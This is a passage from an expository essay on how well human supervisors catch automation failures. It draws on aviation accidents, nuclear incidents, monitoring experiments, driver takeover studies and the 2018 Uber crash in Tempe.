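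The BEA studied thirteen other cases in which A330s and the closely related A340s had lost their airspeed readings in cruise in much the same way. In all of them the aircraft stayed within its flight limits. Altitude varied by about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents of up to 3,500 feet. Yet the investigators found no sign that any crew had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four crews didn't correctly identify the problem. While they waited, the crews mostly held the normal cruise attitude or descended slightly.

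A 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM resembled the Air France accident more closely. Both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. Over the next four minutes the occupants went from nearly twice their normal weight to slightly less than weightless, but the aircraft's altitude never strayed by more than 600 feet.

These events suggest that an ordinary crew could, at the start, survive losing the airspeed in cruise, sometimes without handling it well. The BEA puts "simple" in quotation marks when describing the failure. Air France 447 became so hard because the pilot overcontrolled the aircraft in the first few seconds, in conditions where an error grows quickly, and the signals that followed made the error difficult to see. Ice would have blocked the probes on a hand-flown aircraft too, but a pilot already flying by hand would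 have known what pitch and thrust had just been keeping it level, and could have gone on using them.

However, the accident can't be attributed entirely to this one crew. The BEA considers their initial surprise normal for any crew. Many of the other pilots who heard a stall warning also thought it was false. The investigators conclude that the warning's design and airlines' pilot training don't reliably produce the right response.

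### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2013) lists the damage. Fragments went through the left wing and hit about 650 wires. The aircraft lost one of its two main hydraulic systems, the high-lift devices on the front of the wings, part of its braking, the automatic throttle and the ability to dump fuel. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the three remaining engines were running in backup modes.

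No automatic system could have resolved this alone, so it was a clear example of a case left to the human. The crew landed safely an hour and three quarters later, with no reported injuries on board.

The autopilot still worked, and the captain used it while the first officer went through the procedures that the aircraft's monitoring system displayed. This took about 50 minutes. The crew had plenty of fuel and the aircraft remained controllable, so they flew a holding pattern near the airport. They didn't do everything the monitoring system suggested. For example, they chose not to transfer any more fuel because they couldn't be sure the fuel system was intact. Before the approach, the captain switched off the autopilot to find out how the aircraft handled, then switched it on again. They checked the handling again each time they changed the aircraft's configuration for landing.

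Even the landing calculation needed some judgement. The crew first entered the maximum permitted landing weight, and the computer gave no result because it applied its safety allowance nine times, once for each failed system they had entered. They tried again with the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher. Above the permitted maximum, the computer applied the allowance only once, so the heavier aircraft appeared to need less runway. It calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. On the approach the autopilot disconnected itself twice, and the second time, at about 800 feet, the captain left it off and landed by hand. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

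The extra pilots and experience in the Qantas cockpit may not explain the difference from Air France 447. There were five pilots on the Qantas flight, because one captain was training to check other pilots and another was supervising. They had more than 72,000 flying hours between them, against fewer than 9,500 for the two Air France copilots. But the ATSB thinks the captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way without the others, although they might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks. The Qantas captain also had fewer hours on the type of aircraft he was flying (570 on the A380) than either Air France copilot (807 and 4,479).

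The situations differed at least as much. Qantas 32 was low, in daylight and clear weather, and its autopilot kept flying the aircraft while the crew thought. They had far more to diagnose than the Air France crew, but very little they had to get right in the first ten seconds. The Air France crew had one temporary fault in an undamaged aircraft, but they had to fly it by hand at once, near the limits of its performance. Two accidents are too few to separate the effect of the crew from that of the situation. Still, they make it doubtful that the amount of damage is a good measure of how hard a case is for the supervisor. The state the automation leaves the aircraft in, and whether the automation keeps working, may matter more.

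### The rescues that nobody counts

Accident files are a poor guide to how well people handle residual cases. In the middle column of the 1,000-case example, the supervisor rescues 16 cases and fails on 4. The 4 failures lead to investigations, and each report can truthfully mention human error. The 16 rescues may leave only a line in a logbook. Someone who reads only the accident reports will think that people fail every time the automation needs them, when they fail one time in five.

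The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority commissioned the engineering consultancy ÅF to look for the missing cases in the nuclear industry, occasions when people saved a situation after automation had fallen short or gone wrong. Lackman (2011) wrote the original survey, *Utredning och kartläggning av tillfällen då människan räddat och förbättrat en situation*. The later English paper by Lackman and Söderlund describes two such events in detail, chosen because the operators made a large difference.

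The first was at Vandellos in Spain in October 1989. Vibrations wrecked a turbine and started an oil fire, and hydrogen leaking from the generator exploded. The reactor shut down automatically, but it still needed cooling. The fire melted the pipes that carried compressed air to the valves and burned through electrical cables. Seawater flooded in through a door left open. The temperature came within 5°C of the point at which the plant could have lost all cooling. The operators concentrated on keeping the two remaining main circulation fans running and used handwheels to turn the air-driven valves. They had restored the heat removal system by the next day.

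The second was at Forsmark in Sweden in July 2006. A short circuit outside the plant sent a surge through it that knocked out several backup power units, and two of the four emergency diesel generators failed to connect automatically. The reactor began to shut down, but the operators had lost some of their instruments and couldn't see whether the control rods had gone in. After 22 minutes they connected the two generators by hand, which restored the readings, and confirmed the position of the rods. The later investigation concluded that a meltdown would have been likely if all four power systems had failed and nobody had intervened for eight hours. Two of the four kept working, so the plant was still some way from a meltdown when the operators intervened.

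Neither rescue seems to have needed unusual manual skill. Turning a wheel or connecting a generator isn't difficult, although knowing which one to go to in a dark, flooded building may be. The operators also had minutes or hours to act, and equipment that still let them do so. But at the Swedish nuclear plant the consultants visited, most safety functions were fully automatic, and operators had no way to intervene in them.

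Two hand-picked events can't show how often people save a failed automatic function, and Lackman and Söderlund don't claim they do. They heard many stories from experienced process-industry staff about problems that someone had caught at the very start, but found hardly any records of them. Both rescues they documented came late, when the event was already too big to go unreported.

Missing reports can also make operators look better than they are. An operator who wrongly overrides a working system without causing harm may leave no record. Before Air France 447, other crews had come through airspeed failures without trouble, which helped persuade the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities that the existing procedure was good enough. According to the BEA, this kept them from discovering that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure. Lackman and Söderlund suggest sending observers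 to watch operators at their ordinary work, which would reveal both the small problems operators fix and the mistakes that happen to cause no harm.

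## Noticing that the machine is wrong

Supervisors have to notice that a system is failing before they can rescue it. According to premise 2, this is demanding because they must judge another controller's work as well as the process itself. In several experiments, people who controlled a system by hand noticed a change in it sooner than people who only watched, but among professional pilots landing a simulator, those who only watched noticed sooner.

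### Judging a controller

When a tank that should be at 80 degrees is at 78, a manual operator opens the steam valve. A supervisor has to work out whether the automatic controller has already opened it far enough and, if not, how long to wait before concluding that it won't.

A supervisor can miss a failure or override a system that was working. A more suspicious supervisor makes the first mistake less often and the second more often, so catching most failures is little evidence of skill if the supervisor also raises many false alarms.

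Bainbridge asked how a person can check a computer that the owners installed because it decides better than people do. Suppose a computer makes 100,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, while its supervisor judges the same cases independently and gets 1 in 100 wrong. They will disagree 1,098 times, and the computer will be right in 999 of those cases. A supervisor who overrode the computer every time would turn 100 errors into 1,000. To do no harm with this policy, the supervisor would have to be as accurate as the computer. This is a very strong version of the claim that supervisors need more skill, and they usually can't meet that standard.

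In practice, supervisors usually notice the computer's errors because they have different information, not better judgement. If the computer's thermometer has failed, its normal error rate no longer applies, and a supervisor who reads a second thermometer can detect the failure without being better than the computer at anything. A supervisor who disagrees with the computer therefore has a reason to look for more evidence before overriding it.

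When people have to check the computer's reasoning, Bainbridge wants the computer to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if these are technically less efficient. Otherwise a supervisor who disagrees with the result can't trace where the disagreement began. She also cites a 1980 study by Arye Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

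### Controllers against monitors

Kessel and Wickens made the most direct comparison of controlling and monitoring in *The Internal Model*, which reports an experiment they ran at the University of Illinois in the late 1970s. An *internal model* is a person's learned sense of how a system responds to control. People use it to predict what the system will do next, and when a prediction fails, they can notice that the system has changed. Kessel and Wickens asked whether someone who only watches a system builds as good a model as someone who controls it.

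Their participants used a joystick to follow a moving target with a cursor on a small screen, while a random disturbance also pushed the cursor about. In each direction, the cursor's speed was the sum of two parts. One depended on the stick's current position, with a weight of 1 − *a*, and the other on its past positions added up over time, with a weight of *a*. When a participant centred the stick, the first part stopped at once, but the second carried on until they had pushed the other way.

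Normally *a* was 0.3, so the cursor mostly went where the person pointed it. In a simulated failure, *a* jumped to 0.9. The cursor then behaved more like a heavy object on ice, and the person had to begin each correction earlier to keep it under control. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they hadn't done so within six seconds, the system gradually returned to normal. Each two-and-a-half-minute trial included about five of these failures.

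In the monitoring condition, a simulated autopilot moved the cursor with a human-like delay and small random errors, while the participant watched the same display and pulled the trigger in the same way. Eighteen male students took part over six days, in three groups. One group controlled for three days and then monitored for three, another did the reverse, and the third monitored throughout. On the first day of each three-day block, everyone trained with both the normal and the failed system.

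In the first block, the controllers detected the changes faster and more accurately than the monitors, on a measure of accuracy that accounted for false alarms. The difference was about five times as large as in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which each person did both jobs.

After the switch, people who had controlled first were better monitors than people who were monitoring for the first time. Greater familiarity with the laboratory is unlikely to explain this, because the group that monitored throughout did no better in its second block than in its first. Monitoring first had almost no benefit for later controlling. People who had monitored first had some advantage on their first day of test trials as controllers, but it had disappeared by the second day and was not statistically significant overall. In a journal article on the work, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection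 Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) concluded that monitors with manual experience rely on different cues from monitors without it.

This is good evidence that manual practice helps supervisors. An airline that trained pilots only to watch the autopilot would probably get worse watchers. It isn't evidence that supervisors need more manual skill than manual operators, because Kessel and Wickens didn't measure how much skill either job requires. Their closest comparison was between the groups after they switched roles. The people now controlling still did better than the people now monitoring, even though the monitors had had three days of manual practice. So this kind of change seems harder to detect by watching than by controlling. We don't know whether a more skilled monitor could have closed the gap. A supervisor's real job is also quite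 different from watching for a change that comes every half minute.

### What a controller notices

*The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977), which reports the earlier experiment with five student pilots, gives three reasons why controlling a system might help a person notice a change in it. The person controlling it knows what command they have just given and can compare it with the system's response. They can also give the stick a small push to check whether a suspected change is real. And when the system does change, they start moving their hand differently to compensate, which they may feel.

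That last advantage has a drawback. If the controller compensates well, the cursor stays on target and the display looks normal, so the only sign of trouble is in the controller's own movements. Wickens and Kessel mention cases in which people adapted to a change without noticing it. In their experiment, the controllers were faster than the monitors but slightly less accurate.

The researchers first thought that the controllers' advantage came mainly from the feel of the stick. But when they compared sticks with and without resistance to movement, detection was no worse without it, according to Gawron's review of the field in *Is Something Wrong?* (2019). Perhaps people only need to know what they asked for and see that they didn't get it.

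### Pilots who did better by watching

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, got the opposite result. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated airliner in zero visibility. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways path, its vertical path, both or neither, and the pilot flew the rest. On some approaches, a fault gradually led the aircraft off its path, either sideways or vertically. The pilots noticed the fault significantly faster when the autopilot was controlling the affected direction. By Gawron's account, they missed faults only in a direction they were flying by hand.

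One explanation is workload, which Ephrath and Curry found was highest when the pilots flew by hand and lowest when they monitored. (Gawron's review mistakenly reports the opposite.) A pilot busy flying has less attention left for checking whether the instruments agree. But workload probably isn't the whole explanation. Ephrath and Curry tried to separate its effect from that of the pilot's role, and found that whether the pilot flew or monitored mattered more. Kessel and Wickens also gave their participants a second task, keeping an unstable marker centred with the other hand. This hurt the controllers' detection somewhat more than the monitors', but the controllers still did better.

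The kind of failure may matter more. In the tracking task, the controlled system began to respond differently, so anyone moving the stick had direct evidence of the failure. In the landing task, the aircraft still responded normally, but its guidance was directing it off course. A pilot flying by hand who followed the guidance perfectly would see no deviation from it and feel nothing odd in the controls. To catch the fault, the pilot had to look at other instruments, and a pilot who was only monitoring had more time to do that.

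William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system manually helps people notice a failure if it gives them cues to the failure and leaves them enough attention to use those cues, and otherwise hinders them. Gawron thinks this plausibly reconciles the two sets of results. A recent experiment also fits Rouse's suggestion fairly well.

van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, put 20 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot met two problems, once flying by hand and once on autopilot. In one, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice built up and the nose slowly tried to rise.

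| | On autopilot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice the engine failure | 20.4 seconds | 20.8 seconds |
| Average time to notice the ice | 77.7 seconds | 69.8 seconds |
| Pilots who noticed the ice only as the aircraft began to stall | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 pilots found the engine failure from a gauge. When flying by hand, 13 found it from the way the aircraft moved, and detection took the same time. No gauge showed the ice, so the only clue was that the pilot or autopilot had to keep pushing the nose down. Pilots flying by hand noticed slightly sooner on average, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Two of them noticed only at the stall and seem to have been correcting without realising it, a problem Wickens and Kessel had described.

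The control column in this simulator moved with the autopilot's commands, as it does in many aircraft, although newer designs are dropping this feature. Pilots who rested their hands on the column noticed the ice on average 23 seconds earlier than those who didn't. They had chosen to do so, so they may also have been more attentive. Still, resting a hand on the column takes very little skill and gives a supervisor some of the information a manual operator has.

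### Keeping watch

In all of these experiments people were watching for problems and soon found some, but most supervisors wait much longer. During the Second World War the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and report its rare double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and after that the figure rose only slightly.

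Bainbridge concludes from this work that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". This slightly overstates the case, since Mackworth's watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals after two hours. But a supervisor who misses a quarter of failures is a poor safeguard, and real failures may come several years apart rather than every few minutes.

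Her remedy is an automatic audible alarm, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants make operators write down readings at regular intervals to keep them attentive, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also doesn't want designers to create artificial computer failures to keep people awake, because operators would then stop trusting the system.

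Pilots are much more likely to miss a failure, or to react to it late, when it is hard to see. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures where the autopilot stopped correcting, but 5 of 216 where it slowly steered the aircraft off course. Pilots missed fewer failures when they had a warning light. In a 1997 study by Beringer and Harris, 24 pilots took one to five seconds to react when the autopilot rolled the aircraft rapidly. When an attitude instrument drifted slowly, one of them took 263 seconds.

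### Complacency

Busy supervisors can miss failures, as bored ones do. They may reasonably decide to leave a reliable machine alone and look at something else. Researchers call this *complacency*, although the word suggests a moral failing and the behaviour is often just a way of rationing attention.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to catch any fault that it missed. The proportion of faults that the system caught was constant for some people, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

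After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its misses than people using one whose reliability changed. Surprisingly, the difference depended on whether reliability changed, not on whether it was high or low. People may stop checking once they think they know how a system performs, even when it performs badly. When participants had no other task, they caught the misses very efficiently whatever the system's reliability. This suggests that people can monitor automation, at least for half an hour with a fair number of faults to find.

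A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) in which 30 maritime students dealt with faults in a ship's systems. One diagnostic aid worked by itself, while the other required the students to enter readings first. Both gave the same advice, but the students took more wrong actions with the fully automatic one. When the researchers removed both aids, the students who had entered readings worked more methodically than the others.

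Skill probably protects against this less than premise 2 requires. Gawron summarises a study in which people who looked for engine faults by hand detected 70% of them, while people who monitored an automatic system detected fewer than 40%. Pilots detected more, but still fewer than 60%. All the participants in the icing experiment were professional pilots, and eight of them didn't notice the ice until the aircraft began to stall. Expertise helps people choose what to look at and understand what they see, but it doesn't help while they are looking elsewhere. The more a skilled person trusts a system, the more sensible it will seem to look elsewhere.

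Cars raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on Level 2 driving as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, and others did not. Some drivers who do watch the road still fail to act.

### Three Mile Island

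The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the best-known case of supervisors who were paying close attention and still misjudged an automatic system. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, as designed. The valve should have closed after a few seconds but stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

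When a light on the control panel went out, the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had cut power to the device that held the valve open. No instrument directly showed the valve's position, and none showed the water level in the reactor itself.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system, which was the right response. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that normally has a cushion of steam at the top. The level was rising, and they had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They concluded that the system had too much water and cut the emergency flow back sharply.

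In normal operation, a high water level in the pressuriser means the reactor has plenty of water. This time the water in the reactor was starting to boil, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressuriser. The clue was that the pressure was falling while the level rose. The operators had to notice this among more than a hundred alarms, most of which went off within the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell far behind. The temperature in the pipe beyond the valve was also high, but the valve had been leaking for some time, so a high reading there no longer seemed unusual.

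The valve stayed open for more than two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor had someone close a second valve behind it. By then much of the reactor core was uncovered. About half the core eventually melted, but little radioactivity escaped from the plant.

President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the operators' training might have been adequate for normal running but had paid too little attention to serious accidents. This supports premise 2 in one respect, because recognising that the pressuriser level had become misleading took an understanding of the physics well beyond what following a procedure required. US regulators later required a technical adviser on each shift. But only a remarkable operator could have worked this out in the first few minutes, and a light connected to the valve itself would have made most of that reasoning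 unnecessary. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They closed the line after about 20 minutes and did no serious damage, but the lesson never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

The accident at Three Mile Island also shows the danger of overriding automation. The automatic system had responded correctly, but the operators, who were experienced, confident and acting on what they had been taught, overruled it. If they had been locked out of the emergency pumps, as operators are in some later plants, the core would probably have survived. Supervisors need the skill to leave a machine alone when it is right as well as to catch its mistakes.

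### Does more automation make failures worse?

If supervisors lose track of a process they don't control, handing more of it to the machine should make them worse at dealing with its failures. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The *degree of automation* is higher when the machine also analyses information and chooses actions than when it only gathers information.

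In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely the ranking matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. While the automation worked, people performed better with more of it (0.51). When it broke down and they had to do the job by hand, people who had been using more automation performed worse (−0.34) and were less aware of the situation (−0.29). The harm seemed most likely when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

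These figures show a fairly consistent pattern, but not how much worse people became, so they aren't enough to determine whether the losses during failures outweigh the gains the rest of the time. The experiments also included few professionals doing realistic work.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operators in a simulator of a complete nuclear control room and did not find the effect. Their doubts had been growing for some time. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists a series of studies going back to 1997, most of them run in the research simulator at Halden in Norway. In a later exchange with David Kaber, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results on simple tasks should not be expected to predict performance in a control room.

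Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study could not support that conclusion. Their objections included the kind of automation it used, its lack of a measure of routine performance, and the possibility that it had too few participants to detect the effect.

A study with few expert crews can easily miss a moderate effect, and licensed nuclear operators are hard to recruit in large numbers. But the effect could well be weaker among professionals, who work in teams, train regularly for failures and have good displays, while a typical laboratory participant works alone after an hour or two of practice. If so, the laboratory result may fairly describe what automation does to people without that support, such as ordinary drivers, but be a poor guide to what happens in a well-run control room.

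## How much time the supervisor has

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to act before it does harm. According to premise 3, this is harder for a supervisor than for a manual operator, because the supervisor starts late and knows less about what is happening. It is hardest in driving, where drivers often have only a few seconds. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when action can still prevent harm. *Takeover time* is the part of the time budget that passes before the supervisor's first effective control action.

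### The cost of waiting one second

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s² when a stationary obstacle comes into view 120 metres ahead. It needs 30² / (2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to stop. The car covers the other 64 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the driver must start braking within that time. A manual driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops with about 19 metres to spare.

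Now suppose the car controls its own speed. The supervisor sees the obstacle just as early, but waits one second to see whether the car brakes. It doesn't, and 1.1 seconds remain to start braking and still stop in time. If the supervisor then takes the usual 1.5 seconds to react, the brakes come on with 45 metres left, and the car hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s (48 km/h).

A system that brakes more gently, at 5 m/s², needs 90 metres to stop, so it can safely wait a second after the obstacle appears before braking. During that second, the supervisor can't tell from the car's behaviour whether it is going to brake.

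The supervisor can avoid the risk by always braking at once. But if the car would have handled 9,999 of every 10,000 such obstacles, nearly all of these interventions are unnecessary. The supervisor then does most of the important braking, and the automation is useful mainly on an empty road. The supervisor also never learns how well the car would have handled the obstacles.

So a supervisor who waits needs faster reactions than a manual driver. Few people can react to a surprise in 1.1 seconds, and practice probably doesn't help much. Being ready helps more. A supervisor who already suspects a problem and has a foot over the brake might react in 0.75 seconds, and would stop with 11 metres to spare even after waiting. Looking further ahead also helps, because someone who spots the obstacle at 150 metres gains a second. Good manual drivers also have these skills of anticipation.

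### Measured takeover times

How quickly manual drivers brake depends heavily on what they expect. Marc Green's review *"How Long Does It Take to Stop?"* (2000) gives braking times of about 0.7 seconds when drivers know they will have to brake, 1.25 seconds for ordinary events such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise such as an object moving into the car's path.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages for different experimental conditions ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues summarise the reasons for this variation in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device, and when the request came as a sound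 or vibration as well as on a display. Age had no consistent effect.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent takeovers, in which 26 drivers in a simulator took back control on a motorway at their own pace. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest driver took 25.7 seconds. People evidently use more time when they have it, so an average takeover time doesn't show how quickly a driver could take over if necessary.

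The difference between 2.7 and 1.5 seconds is therefore a misleading measure of the delay automation causes. A driver responding to a request to take over may first have to put down a phone, while a manual driver is already holding the wheel. Simulators may also exaggerate the delay. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a study in which drivers responded faster on real roads, and others in which drivers became faster over several rides.

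Many experiments give drivers a clear request to take over, but at SAE Level 2 drivers may get none. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) cites a series of studies in which drivers met a critical event only about once per session and responded much later than manual drivers, especially when another task took their eyes off the road. In one of these studies, by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed just before a curve while the drivers were busy with a display in the car, and all of them left the road.

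### Taking the wheel before understanding the traffic

A driver can grab the wheel in about a second and still have little idea what the surrounding cars are doing. Most takeover studies time the driver's first action, but drivers take longer to regain stable control and understand the situation.

| What is measured | Approximate time | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a surprise while driving by hand | 1.5 s | Green |
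| First action in a takeover | 2.7 s on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Working out how many cars are nearby | 7–12 s | Lu |
| Looking at the road as much as in manual driving | At least 15 s | Pipkorn and colleagues |
| Steering stably again | Up to 40 s | Merat and colleagues |

The studies used different methods, so the rows aren't successive stages of one takeover. The third row comes from *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020), in which 34 people watched video clips of traffic from a driver's viewpoint, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. They judged the number of cars better after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds.

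In a second experiment, 32 people also had to choose whether to do nothing, brake, swerve left or swerve right. In some clips the car ahead was slowing to a standstill. Even after watching for 9 seconds, participants chose correctly in only 75% of these dangerous scenes. Real supervisors might do slightly better, because someone who has glanced at the road every so often already knows something about the scene, and a driver can often brake first and decide on the rest afterwards.

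These experiments support the part of premise 3 about state knowledge, at least for people who have looked away. They also suggest that greater skill isn't the only remedy. Lu tested one alternative on 41 drivers in a simulator. Twelve seconds before a pedestrian crossing, the car asked the driver to watch the road. If pedestrians then stepped out, the car asked the driver to take over when it was 5 seconds from hitting them. Drivers handled the takeover better with the early request than without it, and reported a lower workload. The same people did better because they had started to rebuild their picture of the road before they needed it.

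### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road already. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether that is enough for drivers to step in when the automation fails. They ran three test-track experiments, with a total of 106 drivers, using automation that was very reliable but needed supervision. After half an hour of uneventful driving, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond.

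Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits didn't prevent this either. The researchers concluded that these drivers had seen the object but hadn't understood that they needed to act.

This is the same problem as the extra second in the worked example, except that some drivers never stopped waiting. Faster reactions wouldn't have helped them, because they never decided to react. The result also weakens the idea that lost state knowledge is the whole problem, since these drivers could see the one fact about the road that mattered. They had good reason to expect the car to deal with it, because the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour.

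Drivers in experiments by de Winter and colleagues also had time to respond and didn't use it. In one experiment, the automation slowed the car to 11 km/h as it approached a red light, then switched off 12 to 20 metres before the junction, which left four to six and a half seconds at that speed. Drivers responded quickly to conspicuous events such as a pedestrian crossing, but they often didn't react when the automation failed at low speed, where a car rolling towards a red light looks much like one that is about to stop.

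### Why rarer failures can be harder to supervise

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the word *supervisability* for how well a person can catch an automatic system's failures. Supervisability depends on the kind of failure and how often failures occur. Like Wiener and Curry, he thinks a moderately reliable system may be the most dangerous. Some invented figures show how this could happen.

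| | Early version | Improved version | Mature version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles between dangerous failures | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Failures that the supervisor misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 |
| Miles between crashes | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 20,000,000 |

The improved car fails a hundredth as often as the early one but crashes twice as often, because its supervisor misses 200 times as large a share of the failures. The mature car's supervisor is nearly useless but seldom needed. Brad Templeton's blog post *Safety Drivers for Robocars* suggests there may be a similar "valley of danger" between ordinary cruise control, which needs so much attention that drivers rarely miss anything, and a car good enough to need no supervision.

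Nobody seems to have measured this curve for real cars, and Koopman's own graphs are hypothetical. The experiments loosely fit the idea. Drivers in the study by de Winter and colleagues met a critical event about every three minutes and responded quickly to the obvious ones, whereas drivers in the rare-failure studies responded late. But those experiments differed in many other ways. The flight-simulator study of complacency by Parasuraman and colleagues fits less well, because people monitored a consistently poor system about as badly as a consistently good one.

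The practical danger for a company improving its software is that it will cut back on supervision as soon as failures become rare. The supervisor in the middle column needs at least as much help staying attentive as the one in the first. More *skill* would probably help little, since experts' attention drifts too.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 43 mph (69 km/h) while an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

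The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, then held back from braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because the software raised many false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the supervisor time to take over, but the car didn't sound an alert until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

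A car at 43 mph that can brake at 8 m/s² must start braking about 1.2 seconds before it would reach an obstacle. The software in Tempe therefore detected the danger at almost exactly the last moment when full braking could have stopped the car, then delayed braking for a second to let the supervisor respond. That delay used up the remaining time, whereas in the worked example the time is lost while the supervisor waits for the car to act.

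The supervisor had been looking down at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about one second before the impact, too late for any human to stop the car. To stop in time with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the supervisor would have had to notice Herzberg at least 2.7 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It listed the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause, and included Uber's poor oversight of its supervisors and its failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors.

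An ordinary driver who was paying attention would probably have coped, so the crash is weak evidence that people can't take over in time, although it is often cited as proof. It is also weak evidence about how much skill supervising takes. It doesn't fit the simplest version of supervisability either, because frequent failures hadn't kept this supervisor's eyes on the road. According to *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Uber's cars reportedly needed help about once every 13 miles, compared with the once every 80,000 miles that Google once reported. The supervisor had driven the same route dozens of times, and may have learned where help was usually necessary.

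### The driving instructor

People often argue that supervising an automated car takes more skill than driving by comparing the supervisor to a driving instructor. An instructor also watches someone else drive and has to step in when they make a mistake, and most people accept that this takes more skill than ordinary driving.

Five days after the crash in Tempe, the software engineer Michael Jackson argued on a mailing list that supervising a self-driving car is a worse job than instructing a learner driver (*Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, 2018). An instructor can tell a learner to slow down, he wrote, but a supervisor can't give the software that order. Jackson adds that a driver's awareness at any moment depends partly on what they saw earlier. For example, someone who has watched a cyclist start to push a bike across the far side of the road is ready for her to keep coming.

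The point about giving orders is only partly right, because many systems let the driver lower the set speed. But an instructor does have more warning. A learner who is about to miss a red light may be looking the wrong way or still have a foot on the accelerator, so the instructor can say "brake" several seconds before having to use the second pedal. Most automated cars give few such clues, and the supervisor may not know what the car will do until it starts to do it.

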